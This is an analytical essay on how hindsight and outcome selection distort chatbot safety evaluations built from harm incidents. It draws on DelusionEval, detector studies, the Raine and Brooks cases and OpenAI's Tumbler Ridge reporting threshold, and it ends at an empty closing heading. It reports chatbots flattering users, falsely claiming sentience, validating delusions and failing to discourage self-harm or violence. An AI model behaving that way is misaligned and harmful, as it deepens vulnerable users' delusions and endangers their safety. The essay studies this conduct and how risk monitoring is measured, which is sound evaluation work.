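# Hindsight and outcome selection bias in safety evaluations built from incidents

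## How evaluations are built from incidents, and where the outcome gets in

Hindsight bias and outcome selection are two sources of error in safety evaluations that researchers build from past incidents. After a suicide, a psychotic episode or an attack, relatives, journalists, lawyers and researchers sometimes obtain the person's earlier conversations with a chatbot. Those conversations often seem full of warnings to readers who know the ending, but such readers tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. Researchers can also use the conversations to test whether software notices people in danger, but a test set containing only bad endings can make harm look easier to detect than it is. Psychologists, doctors and accident investigators encountered both problems long before chatbots existed.

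### What a risk detector does

A risk detector reads conversations and flags those that suggest coming harm. It can be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), a language model or a human reviewer. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small classifier over active conversations on its website. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide, a banner points the user to helplines. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, aimed at misuse, in which Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation after each reply, giving the kind of harm involved and a priority score for human review.

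Some flags reach people outside the company. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and the company planned to let adults name a trusted contact who would get similar alerts. A needless message to a parent can do much more harm than a needless banner, which irritates the user for a moment, so it matters how often a detector is wrong and in which direction.

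Sensitivity, known as recall in machine learning, is the share of truly harmful cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision, known as positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Calculating sensitivity requires only harmful cases. The false positive rate requires harmless cases, and precision requires both, in the same proportion as in actual use.

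All of these rates depend on what counts as "truly harmful". Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on one model flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. Using another classifier's labels as the standard is reasonable for monitoring misuse, but those labels don't show whether anyone was later hurt. After a death, the quantity at issue is detectability, which is a more demanding measure. It is the chance that a detector with no knowledge of the outcome would have flagged the conversation in time. "In time" means by the index time, when the detector must decide using only what came before.

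### From a reported harm to a test item

An incident-built evaluation set is a test set made from conversations already known to have preceded harm. The process starts when someone reports that a person came to harm. Researchers obtain the logs from the person, the family, a court file or a journalist, then cut a passage out of what may be thousands of messages and label it. They run detectors on the passages and count how many the detectors flag.

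Chat logs are hard to get, which affects what material researchers use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these users came from a support group for people reporting such harm, and others had already appeared in widely read news stories. Other researchers work from published accounts. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to expand 18 reported cases into 2,160 fictional scenarios. Both projects set out to study how chatbots behave, not to measure a risk detector, but a detector test built from their material would start from the same cases.

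Knowledge of the outcome can affect which cases people record, which passage researchers choose, how they label it, and which harmless conversations are missing from the set. The resulting bias is sometimes an error of judgment and sometimes a property of the data.

Hindsight bias is judging an outcome to have been more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began measuring it in experiments in the 1970s. A related error, outcome bias, is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Suppose a moderator read a conversation, saw nothing urgent and moved on, and the user later died. A reviewer who now finds the warning obvious may be showing hindsight bias. A reviewer who concedes that the warning was faint but still calls the decision bad because of the death is showing outcome bias.

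Outcome selection means choosing conversations for a data set by what happened afterwards. It can make a classifier's score misleading even if nobody misjudges a conversation and the classifier has no information about how any of them ended. Hiding the outcomes from reviewers would not fix this, because the outcomes have already determined which conversations are in the set.

### Which harms become known cases

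*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes entry into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI, and a record of it has to exist and survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. Biases at these filters multiply. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard pass most easily, while slow and diffuse harms are mostly filtered out.

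Researchers who work with these databases agree that they favour discrete, newsworthy events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependency or subtle persuasion "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, write that the press prefers surprising and controversial stories, and that incident data generally reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur.

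The gap between how often chatbots fail and how often incident databases record it can be very wide. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that when US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. In the incident monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, after removing duplicates and general trend stories. The estimate is rough because it extends one company's published rates to the whole market. The two counts also measure different things, since the estimate covers poor replies and the individual cases involved suicide, self-harm or murder. But that difference is itself a result of outcome selection because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, such conversations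 rarely enter a database unless physical harm followed.

A small sample misleads about detectability when whatever makes a case known also makes it easy to detect. There is some reason to expect this with chatbot conversations, because a person who writes openly about suicide leaves a record that a family can find and a lawyer can cite. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that in the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against OpenAI, the parents allege that the company's own monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son. Someone who told a chatbot very little might die without anyone thinking to look at the chats.

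An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose 100 conversations were followed by harm. The user made explicit statements in 40 of them and did not in the other 60, the quiet cases. Half of the explicit cases and a tenth of the quiet ones become known incidents. A detector catches 95% of explicit cases and 20% of quiet ones.

| Invented example | Explicit | Quiet | All | Sensitivity |
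|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 40 | 60 | 100 | |
| Flagged among them | 38 | 12 | 50 | 50% |
| Known incidents | 20 | 6 | 26 | |
| Flagged among them (expected) | 19 | 1.2 | 20.2 | 78% |

The detector scores 78% on the known incidents but only 50% on all 100. The entire difference arises because explicit cases make up 40% of the harm but 77% of the test set. Collecting more incidents through the same channels would not help, because the score would converge on 78% rather than 50%.

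Suppose each harmful conversation has some chance of becoming known and some chance of being flagged by the detector. The expected error in the measured sensitivity equals the covariance of those two chances (how much they rise and fall together) divided by the average chance of becoming known. In the example, that is 0.072 / 0.26, or about 0.28, which is the gap between 50% and 78%. If the two chances are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and even a heavily filtered set gives the right sensitivity on average. If cases that are harder to detect are more likely to become known, the error is negative.

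The 95% for explicit cases is also an assumption, and may be too high. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on a trial with over a dozen newly created teen accounts, each linked to a parent. The testers wrote openly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and no alert reached the parents' side. A missing alert does not show whether the detector missed the messages or a later step blocked the alert. But because the testers wrote their own prompts, they could check the alerts without waiting for an incident, and no real outcome influenced what they wrote.

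### The passage and the label

Once a case is known, someone has to choose which part of the log to use, and a person who knows the ending will be drawn to the messages that fit it. Lawyers do this openly because their job is to argue a case. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint in that same suit used "selective portions" of the teenager's chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. As the defendant, OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, anyone who built test items from the complaint alone would have relied on one side's excerpts, and a defence filing would have had the opposite slant. Researchers also select, though for better reasons. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built the *DelusionEval* benchmark from real logs and kept only windows that showed the behaviour they wanted to test.

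The outcome can also enter more subtly through the index time, the point at which the detector has to make its decision. Suppose the test passage consists of the last fifty messages before an attack. Nobody knew at the time that they were the last fifty. A deployed detector would have had to decide again after every message, for months, about this user and every other user, and each decision could have produced a false alarm. The test requires only one decision, at a moment chosen because an attack followed. Researchers can avoid this by setting the index time with a rule that ignores the ending, such as every hundredth message, and withholding everything that came later.

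Labels raise a similar difficulty because they can record either what a passage contains, such as a statement of intent, or what happened afterwards. In a set built from incidents, annotators can easily confuse the two and label a vague remark "high risk" because its writer later died. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had a language model annotate each of their 18 cases with a harmful action by the chatbot and the psychological outcome, then generated 2,160 scenarios from those pairs. The pairing is defensible for their purpose, which was to find out how chatbots fail people in distress. It would be much less defensible for measuring how early a detector could have flagged trouble, because all the scenarios come from cases that ended badly.

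Careful readers disagree about such material anyway. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated chatbot replies on mental health agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies, not the danger to a user, but when trained people disagree on roughly a quarter of the items, knowing the outcome could easily change a label.

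Some researchers label text by its source instead of judging each piece individually. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a classifier for delusion-related language trained on Reddit posts that were labeled by the forum they appeared in. When two annotators read 100 of the posts, their labels matched the forum labels for 80. "Comes from a fatal case" is also a label based on source, and there is no particular reason to think it fits individual passages any better.

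### The harmless conversations that are missing

A detector that flagged every conversation would score 100% on a test set containing only harmful ones. This is the most obvious flaw in a set built from incidents, but people still overlook it, perhaps because each item looks so alarming on its own.

Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, tested whether AI agents, which act through software tools, would carry out a proposed workplace action or hold it for review. Some scenarios came from well-known public incidents. For 13 of these they wrote a mirror, a scenario that looked much the same on the surface but contained evidence that the action was authorised and safe. Across 30 model configurations, the models were right 98.5% of the time on the famous incidents and 63.8% on the mirrors. In one pair, every configuration held a plan to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients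 by an unlawful method, but 24 of the 30 also wrongly held a single, fully checked notice. There were only 13 mirrors, and actions by software agents differ from conversations with people in distress. Still, a test on the incidents alone would have suggested that the models could tell dangerous actions from safe ones, when to a fair extent they were reacting to a scenario's resemblance to a known incident.

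Even a set that includes harmless conversations can mislead if it has too few of them, because a detector's precision depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations or users that are followed by the harm. In a second invented example, 1 in every 10,000 conversations is harmful, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. In a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

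Writing s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, the calculation is:

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

On a test in which half the conversations are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. The classifier in *AI Psychosis* had a precision of 0.94 on posts held out from a pool the researchers assembled from 1,500 delusion-related and 1,500 other posts. Its precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where delusion-related language is much rarer.

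Real base rates depend on what one counts. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of warning signs, and the share of users who later come to harm is presumably far smaller. Even at 0.15%, the invented detector would have a precision of only about 12%. OpenAI likewise notes that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. People also have to read what the detector flags, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

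### When selection makes detection look harder

The errors described so far mostly lead to overconfidence, but selection can also understate what a system can do, and developers sometimes choose their material so that it does. OpenAI picks examples for its pre-deployment tests that are highly likely to draw out bad responses, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Anthropic asked its models to take over real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older models had begun and had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these conversations, compared with 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk. The two tests differ in format as well as selection, and both measure replies rather than detection. Neither number would be a sensible guide to how the model usually behaves.

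For a risk detector, this happens when a test set contains only cases that an existing detector missed. In the first invented example, the detector missed 50 of the 100 harmful conversations, 2 explicit and 48 quiet. It would score zero on a set made of those 50 because the set contains only its misses. Suppose a second detector has the same catch rates for explicit and quiet cases, but its misses within each group are unrelated to the first detector's. It also catches half of all the harmful conversations, but its expected score on this set is 23%.

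Such a set can form without anyone intending it. If a flag brings help in time, the harm does not happen and no incident is recorded, so the data leave out the detector's successes and keep its failures. When a company tests its detector on incidents from its own service, the set may be too easy, because explicit cases are the ones that become known, and also too hard, because the cases its safeguards resolved never became incidents. The score alone does not show which effect is larger.

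## A benchmark made from the chats of people who were harmed: DelusionEval

DelusionEval tests how chatbots reply to users who show signs of delusion. Every conversation in it comes from a person who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose family did. Moore and colleagues released it in August 2026. They described each step of the selection and then reran one of the original chatbots on the finished set. Comparing the rerun with the original replies gives some idea of how much selection can inflate a score.

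### Nineteen logs and no comparison group

DelusionEval's material comes from an earlier study by an overlapping team, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot keep reinforcing each other's troubling behaviour. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey that asked volunteers for their chat logs. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists also referred some participants.

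The team then dropped logs that were not in English, were hard to parse, or had no apparent evidence of delusions, which left 19. The last exclusion is reasonable in a study of delusional spirals, but it means that the presence of delusional thinking in all 19 logs reflects how the team selected them and can't be treated as a finding.

Other patterns are harder to interpret. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and all received messages in which it misrepresented its sentience or its abilities. These patterns are useful warning signs only if they are rarer among people who talk to chatbots for hours a day and come to no harm, and the study included no such people. The researchers also developed their list of 28 user and chatbot behaviours by reading these same logs, and kept the ones that seemed worrying and were reasonably common there. They say the list describes what happened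 to their participants, and they do not suggest using it to tell delusional logs from others.

A larger sample gathered in the same way has the same gap. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the Human Line Project's website. Of these, 95 were first-hand and 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 reports (55.1%) described delusional beliefs, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102 (49.0%). The other 83 reports, of which only 9 described validation, don't provide a comparison group, because a report that describes no clear delusion gives the raters few beliefs that a chatbot could have validated.

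The cases also look different depending on who reports them. Loss of insight appeared more often in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones, by 37.9 percentage points. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, and that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases. They describe their results as preliminary signal detection, not as evidence of prevalence or cause. The 185 reports do not independently confirm the 19 logs, because both studies included people from the same support group.

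### From logs to test items

To build DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues cut the conversations into overlapping windows of 20 messages and dropped conversations with fewer than 10 messages. They focused on 16 chatbot behaviours from the earlier list, in five categories: sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), delusional content, claims of a relationship with the user, helping with harm, and discouraging harm. For each behaviour, they calculated the share of messages in each window that showed it and kept the windows above the 90th percentile. If that left too few windows, they lowered the cutoff five points at a time.

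Next, a language model, GPT-5.1, rated the windows. It gave higher ratings to those that stayed on one topic, made sense without the earlier conversation and showed the behaviour clearly. Eight members of the team then read the candidates to confirm that each window showed its behaviour. They stopped at 50 windows per behaviour, or when the candidates ran out. The finished set has 589 unique histories from 18 people. Each person contributed between 3 and 99 windows, and all the windows in which a chatbot helped with violence came from four participants.

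To test a chatbot, the researchers give it the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and ask for a reply. GPT-5.1 then judges whether the reply shows the behaviour. For the next message, they return to the original transcript, so the tested chatbot's replies never alter the conversation.

The set therefore has two layers of outcome selection. The researchers chose the people because harm had followed, and the moments because the chatbot had behaved in a particular way. The second layer has a large effect on the measured rates. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages across all the logs, but in 81.1% of the original replies in the windows chosen for that behaviour.

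### The same chatbot, run again

About 64% of the original replies in the windows came from GPT-4o. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same histories again, it behaved much better. Sycophancy fell from 62.2% of the original replies to 35.5% of the new ones, delusional behaviour from 86.2% to 50.3%, claims of a relationship from 67.0% to 36.0%, and help with harm from 11.7% to 6.7%. The researchers write that they expected this, because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations.

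This effect is called regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme score, part of that score is usually luck, which does not carry over to the next measurement. Suppose a chatbot flatters its user in 40% of replies, at random, and someone divides its conversations into 1,000 windows of ten replies. By chance, about 55 windows will contain seven or more flattering replies, and about 73% of the replies in those windows will be flattering. If the unchanged chatbot answers again in those 55 windows, it will flatter in about 40% of replies.

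In real conversations the history matters too. A user who keeps asking about the chatbot's soul will tend to get replies about its soul, so some of the difference between windows persists. A simple approximation is:

expected rerun rate = m + r × (s − m)

Here m is the average over all windows, s is the rate in the selected windows, and r is the correlation between a window's rate on one run and its rate on the next. The rate falls to the average if r is 0, as in the invented example, and does not fall if r is 1.

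For four behaviours, the two studies together give the average, the selected rate and the rerun rate.

| Chatbot behaviour | All chatbot messages in the logs | Original replies, selected windows | GPT-4o rerun, same windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 81.8% | 45.1% |
| Says that others admire the user | 3.6% | 30.3% | 14.7% |
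| Summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 75.2% | 21.7% |

The first three rows look like regression to the mean, because the rerun rate falls between the average and the selected rate. For sentience, r would be about 0.4 if selection were the only cause. The last row does not fit this pattern, because regression can pull a rate back towards the average but not past it, and 21.7% is well below the average of 36.3%. Different language models labelled the first column and the other two, which may account for some of the overshoot. Otherwise, something about the rerun must have differed from the original chats.

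### Other reasons for the drop

The mix of original models may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it. Besides GPT-4o, about 26% of the original replies came from unknown models, 8% from versions of GPT-5 and 2% from others. If GPT-4o had originally shown delusional behaviour at its rerun rate of 50.3%, the remaining 36% of replies would have needed an impossible rate of about 149% to bring the total to 86.2%. The same calculation for sycophancy gives 109%. Both figures assume that the mix of models was similar in each category, but the figure for delusional behaviour is so far above 100% that the assumption probably doesn't matter much there.

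The version of GPT-4o is a better candidate explanation. The rerun used a version from November 2024. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and that ChatGPT began to remember material across chats that same month. In most of their reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Some of the original replies may therefore have come from a more sycophantic version than the one in the rerun.

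The setting also differed, because Moore and colleagues reached GPT-4o through its API, the interface that programmers use, without ChatGPT's memory or its hidden instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit built on 56 conversations of 20 turns, compares APIs with chat interfaces because people talk to chatbots through the chat interface, but researchers almost never test it.

The original chatbots had also seen everything earlier in the conversation, while the models in the rerun were given at most 20 messages. Moore and colleagues tested the effect of this on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, by restoring earlier messages from the same conversations. Adding 350 messages raised the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a regression that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages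 raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and claims of a relationship by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Sycophancy and help with harm showed no clear change.

The context effect matters to anyone who tests chatbots on short exchanges, but it seems too small to explain the drop in GPT-4o. If GPT-4o responded to context as GPT-5.4 did, and the effect stayed linear, closing a 36-point gap in delusional behaviour would take about 900 extra messages. The researchers had also favoured windows that depended little on earlier messages.

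Moore and colleagues chose some windows because the original chatbot had done something good, such as discouraging violence. If the rerun simply used a safer version in a safer setting, discouragement should have become more common, and a shorter context should also have increased it. Regression to the mean would make it less common, because the selection favoured moments when the chatbot happened to do well. Discouragement of violence fell from 19.1% to 7.2%, while discouragement of self-harm hardly changed, going from 28.0% to 30.0%. The violence figure rests on only 20 windows from four people, so this is weak evidence, but the fall is difficult to explain without some regression.

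Selection and the changed conditions probably both contributed to the drop, in proportions that nobody has measured. The original replies exaggerate how GPT-4o usually behaved in such conversations to the extent that selection caused the drop, and the rerun understates what users experienced to the extent that the version, memory or context caused it. Moore and colleagues emphasise the changed conditions in their discussion and warn that the benchmark may underestimate real rates.

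Running GPT-4o on windows drawn at random from the same logs could separate regression to the mean from the effect of the changed conditions. Without selection, there would be no regression to the mean, so any remaining gap would come from the changed conditions. The GPT-4o run cost about $100, but someone would also have to remove personal details from the new windows by hand, which is as slow as before.

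Until someone does this, the original transcripts are a poor baseline for measuring progress. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, which is 70.6 points below the originals but only 34.7 points below the GPT-4o rerun, so comparing both models on the same test halves the apparent improvement.

### What the benchmark is for

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval to measure how a chatbot replies once a conversation has reached a dangerous point, not to show that anyone could have predicted these users' harm, so it makes sense to choose dangerous conversations. A random sample of chats would consist largely of recipes, homework and code, and it would have to be enormous to include even a few people telling a chatbot that it is conscious and that they must act on its behalf.

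Earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions used invented conversations, often with a second language model playing the user. Moore and colleagues found the real logs highly idiosyncratic, shaped by each person's circumstances over a long period, and doubt that a simulation would produce anything similar. They argue that any safe chatbot has to perform well on these conversations because real people had them, an argument that does not depend on how common such people are.

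I think the defence succeeds for most of what the paper reports.

DelusionEval is sound evidence that particular models still reply badly when given particular histories. Delusional behaviour ranged from 11.2% of replies for GPT-5.4 mini to 70.0% for Grok 4.20, and larger or newer models were not reliably better. Since every model faced the same histories, selection does not create these differences in the way it inflates the original baseline. Leaving out any one participant did not reverse the comparisons the researchers highlighted. A developer could also use the benchmark to check whether a fix works.

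Rankings still warrant some caution. Most of the windows are moments when GPT-4o behaved in a marked way, so they test its weaknesses more thoroughly than those of other models, such as Claude. Every model tested also inherits GPT-4o's side of the conversation, and Moore and colleagues note that the tested model might never have reached such a point by itself.

Without conversations from people who came to no harm, the set cannot show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use, or whether the behaviours make harm more likely. The context result has a similar limit, because the restored messages came from the same troubled conversations. Testing whether length alone has this effect would require long conversations about other things.

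The set is even less suited to testing a risk detector. An evaluator could use it to measure sensitivity, but only on windows that several rounds of filtering had picked as clear examples, and could not use it to measure a false positive rate. The set lacks matched controls, which researchers who study online discussion have used for years. The chat-log study comes close to recommending them when it urges companies to share worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm.

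### Detecting behaviours instead of harm

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that a monitoring system cannot detect harm from a single reply, because harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. They propose detecting eight defined behaviors instead. Four are claims by the chatbot to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. The others are encouraging attachment, presenting itself as a replacement for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement, and helping the user violate someone's privacy.

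The researchers fixed the definitions first and then generated 47,062 chatbot replies, using prompts meant to provoke the behaviours. A language model labelled each reply three times for each behaviour, and the researchers kept the majority label. One person checked a sample of 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. The best detector uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious replies, then flags only those that a language model confirms.

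This detector had an average precision of 0.86 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.76 on human-labelled replies that the researchers had held back for testing. These figures measure how well it detects behaviours such as claiming to have emotions, not how many of the users were in danger. The test replies came from prompts designed to provoke the behaviours, so precision could be lower in ordinary use.

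Akpinar and colleagues then ran the two-stage detector on real conversations. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies from DelusionEval and 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detector flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, so its rate on WildChat shouldn't be higher than the language model's alone, which was 0.4%. Judgments can vary between runs, but a gap that large suggests an error, perhaps two swapped numbers. Depending on which figure is right, the DelusionEval rate was about 10 or 37 times the WildChat rate.

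Neither ratio is evidence that the detector separates harmed users from others. Moore and colleagues chose many of the DelusionEval windows because the chatbot claimed to be sentient or expressed love, and this detector looks for similar behaviours. WildChat also differs in its models and in what people used them for, and nobody knows how its users fared afterwards. Akpinar and colleagues do not claim that the detector separates the two groups. They state that they cannot estimate recall or prevalence in these outside collections because they checked only replies that a detector had flagged.

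The results on a third collection are closer to what a comparison would need. It contains 2,123 excerpts of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users posted on Reddit. The language model working alone flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's replies for claiming to have a physical body. Many of the flagged replies contained role-play stage directions, such as a hug written between asterisks. People who enjoy that kind of role-play could trigger many flags without being in any trouble.

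The researchers also found that flags cluster in DelusionEval. After one flagged reply, the next was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same behaviour, depending on the behaviour. They argue that this supports tracking patterns over time. Some of the clustering must come from how the set was built, though, because Moore and colleagues picked windows in which a behaviour occurred repeatedly. Randomly chosen stretches of conversation would give a fairer estimate of how much flags cluster.

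Even so, the proposal removes one way hindsight can bias the results, because an annotator can decide whether a reply claims consciousness without knowing what happened to the user. Outcomes still somewhat influence which behaviours are listed, since the researchers drew partly on studies of people who had been harmed. Akpinar and colleagues accept that linking the behaviours to later harm would take a separate study that follows users over time.

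### Two known cases, scored afterwards

The same questions arise when someone runs a detector over a single notorious chat log. In 2025, Allan Brooks spent about three weeks convinced by ChatGPT that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness, and he stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript and ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public.

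Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These figures come from a sample of 200 messages, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler argued that OpenAI already had tools that would have detected the problem.

The classifiers clearly reacted to Brooks's transcript, but how much that means depends on how they would score other people's. His 85% for agreement would be a strong signal if an ordinary heavy user's chats scored 20%, but would hardly stand out if they scored 80%. There is some reason to suspect a high background rate, at least for general warmth. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 gave positive affirmation in 61.7% of replies in the windows chosen for that behaviour, but endorsed delusions in only 1.2% of replies in the windows chosen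 for delusion endorsement. One reply that received the maximum score for affirmation congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety.

The second case is the wrongful-death suit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI over the 16-year-old's suicide in April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last image he uploaded, on the day he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk.

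Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* describes this part of the suit as an analysis of how the risk assessments performed. The counts suggest that the text classifier repeatedly detected explicit messages and that the image classifier missed something terrible. But the analysis covers only half of performance, because the counts don't show how many other users would have triggered the same flags. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim of up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content, but accuracy is a weak measure for anything rare. If one message in 500 concerned self-harm, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

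The weekly counts are more useful than the totals because a company could have acted on them at the time, while the total of 377 was known only at the end. But a count also rises when someone writes more. According to the complaint, the teenager went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, an increase roughly as large as the increase in flags. The flagged share of his messages may have changed much less than the number of flags. That does not make the messages less serious, and a company can have good reason to respond to an explicit statement about suicide without predicting what the person will do.

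OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same log, though both sides' counts could be accurate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the suit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it.

A fairer test of foresight would include everyone who used ChatGPT as heavily over the same months. OpenAI could run the same classifier on all their chats, week by week, and count how many users passed 20 flags. If only a handful did, an alert at that level would have been practical, and the failure to send one would look much worse. If tens of thousands did, and nearly all of them survived, the company would have faced a harder choice about whom to contact and how. Most users with that many flags would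 probably still have needed some help, even if very few were about to die.

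## The Tumbler Ridge account: a reporting threshold changed after the attack

An automated system at OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, staff read it, and the company banned it about eight months before the attacker killed eight people in the remote Canadian town. OpenAI did not tell the police. It now says it would report the account under its current criteria, but that alone does not make the criteria better.

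### From the ban to the attack

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. After the automated system detected the account in June 2025, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

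On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, then 18, killed eight people, six of them at a school, and died by suicide. About 25 others were hurt, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account used by the same person, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and passed it to the police. O'Leary's letter does not describe the second account's contents, so the public cannot tell whether it offered a later and better chance to see the danger. A lower threshold for calling the police would not have helped with an account nobody at OpenAI had connected to the ban.

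The public cannot judge the first account either. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Most people debating how obvious the danger was have never read the conversations, so they rely on other people's descriptions.

### What OpenAI changed

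In the days after the attack became a political issue, OpenAI said that reviewers reported a conversation if they found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. The letter implies that reviewers had previously looked for those details, but it does not quote the old rules.

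OpenAI kept the words "imminent" and "credible" in its reporting standard after the change. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how trained staff read flagged conversations in context, dismiss those that look low-risk and escalate the most serious for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It changed what evidence can satisfy this standard, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the threshold moved.

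The word "imminent" fits this case poorly because the attack came about eight months after the ban. A reviewer who decided in June 2025 that no attack was imminent was right in the ordinary sense of the word. If reviewers would refer the account under the current criteria, either they now count dangers many months away as imminent, or they would have expected an attack much sooner than it came. Neither possibility would make a referral wrong, but both suggest that the written standard is a poor guide to what staff do.

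Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which would put at least some of the revision before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect. If OpenAI had settled the new criteria before 10 February, the attack did not shape them, and the shooter's account is a slightly fairer test of them. But OpenAI would then also have had a record of a banned account that met its new criteria for referral to the police, and reviewing old bans might have found it in time. O'Leary also promised further changes based on what happened in Tumbler Ridge.

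### Why one account cannot test the rule

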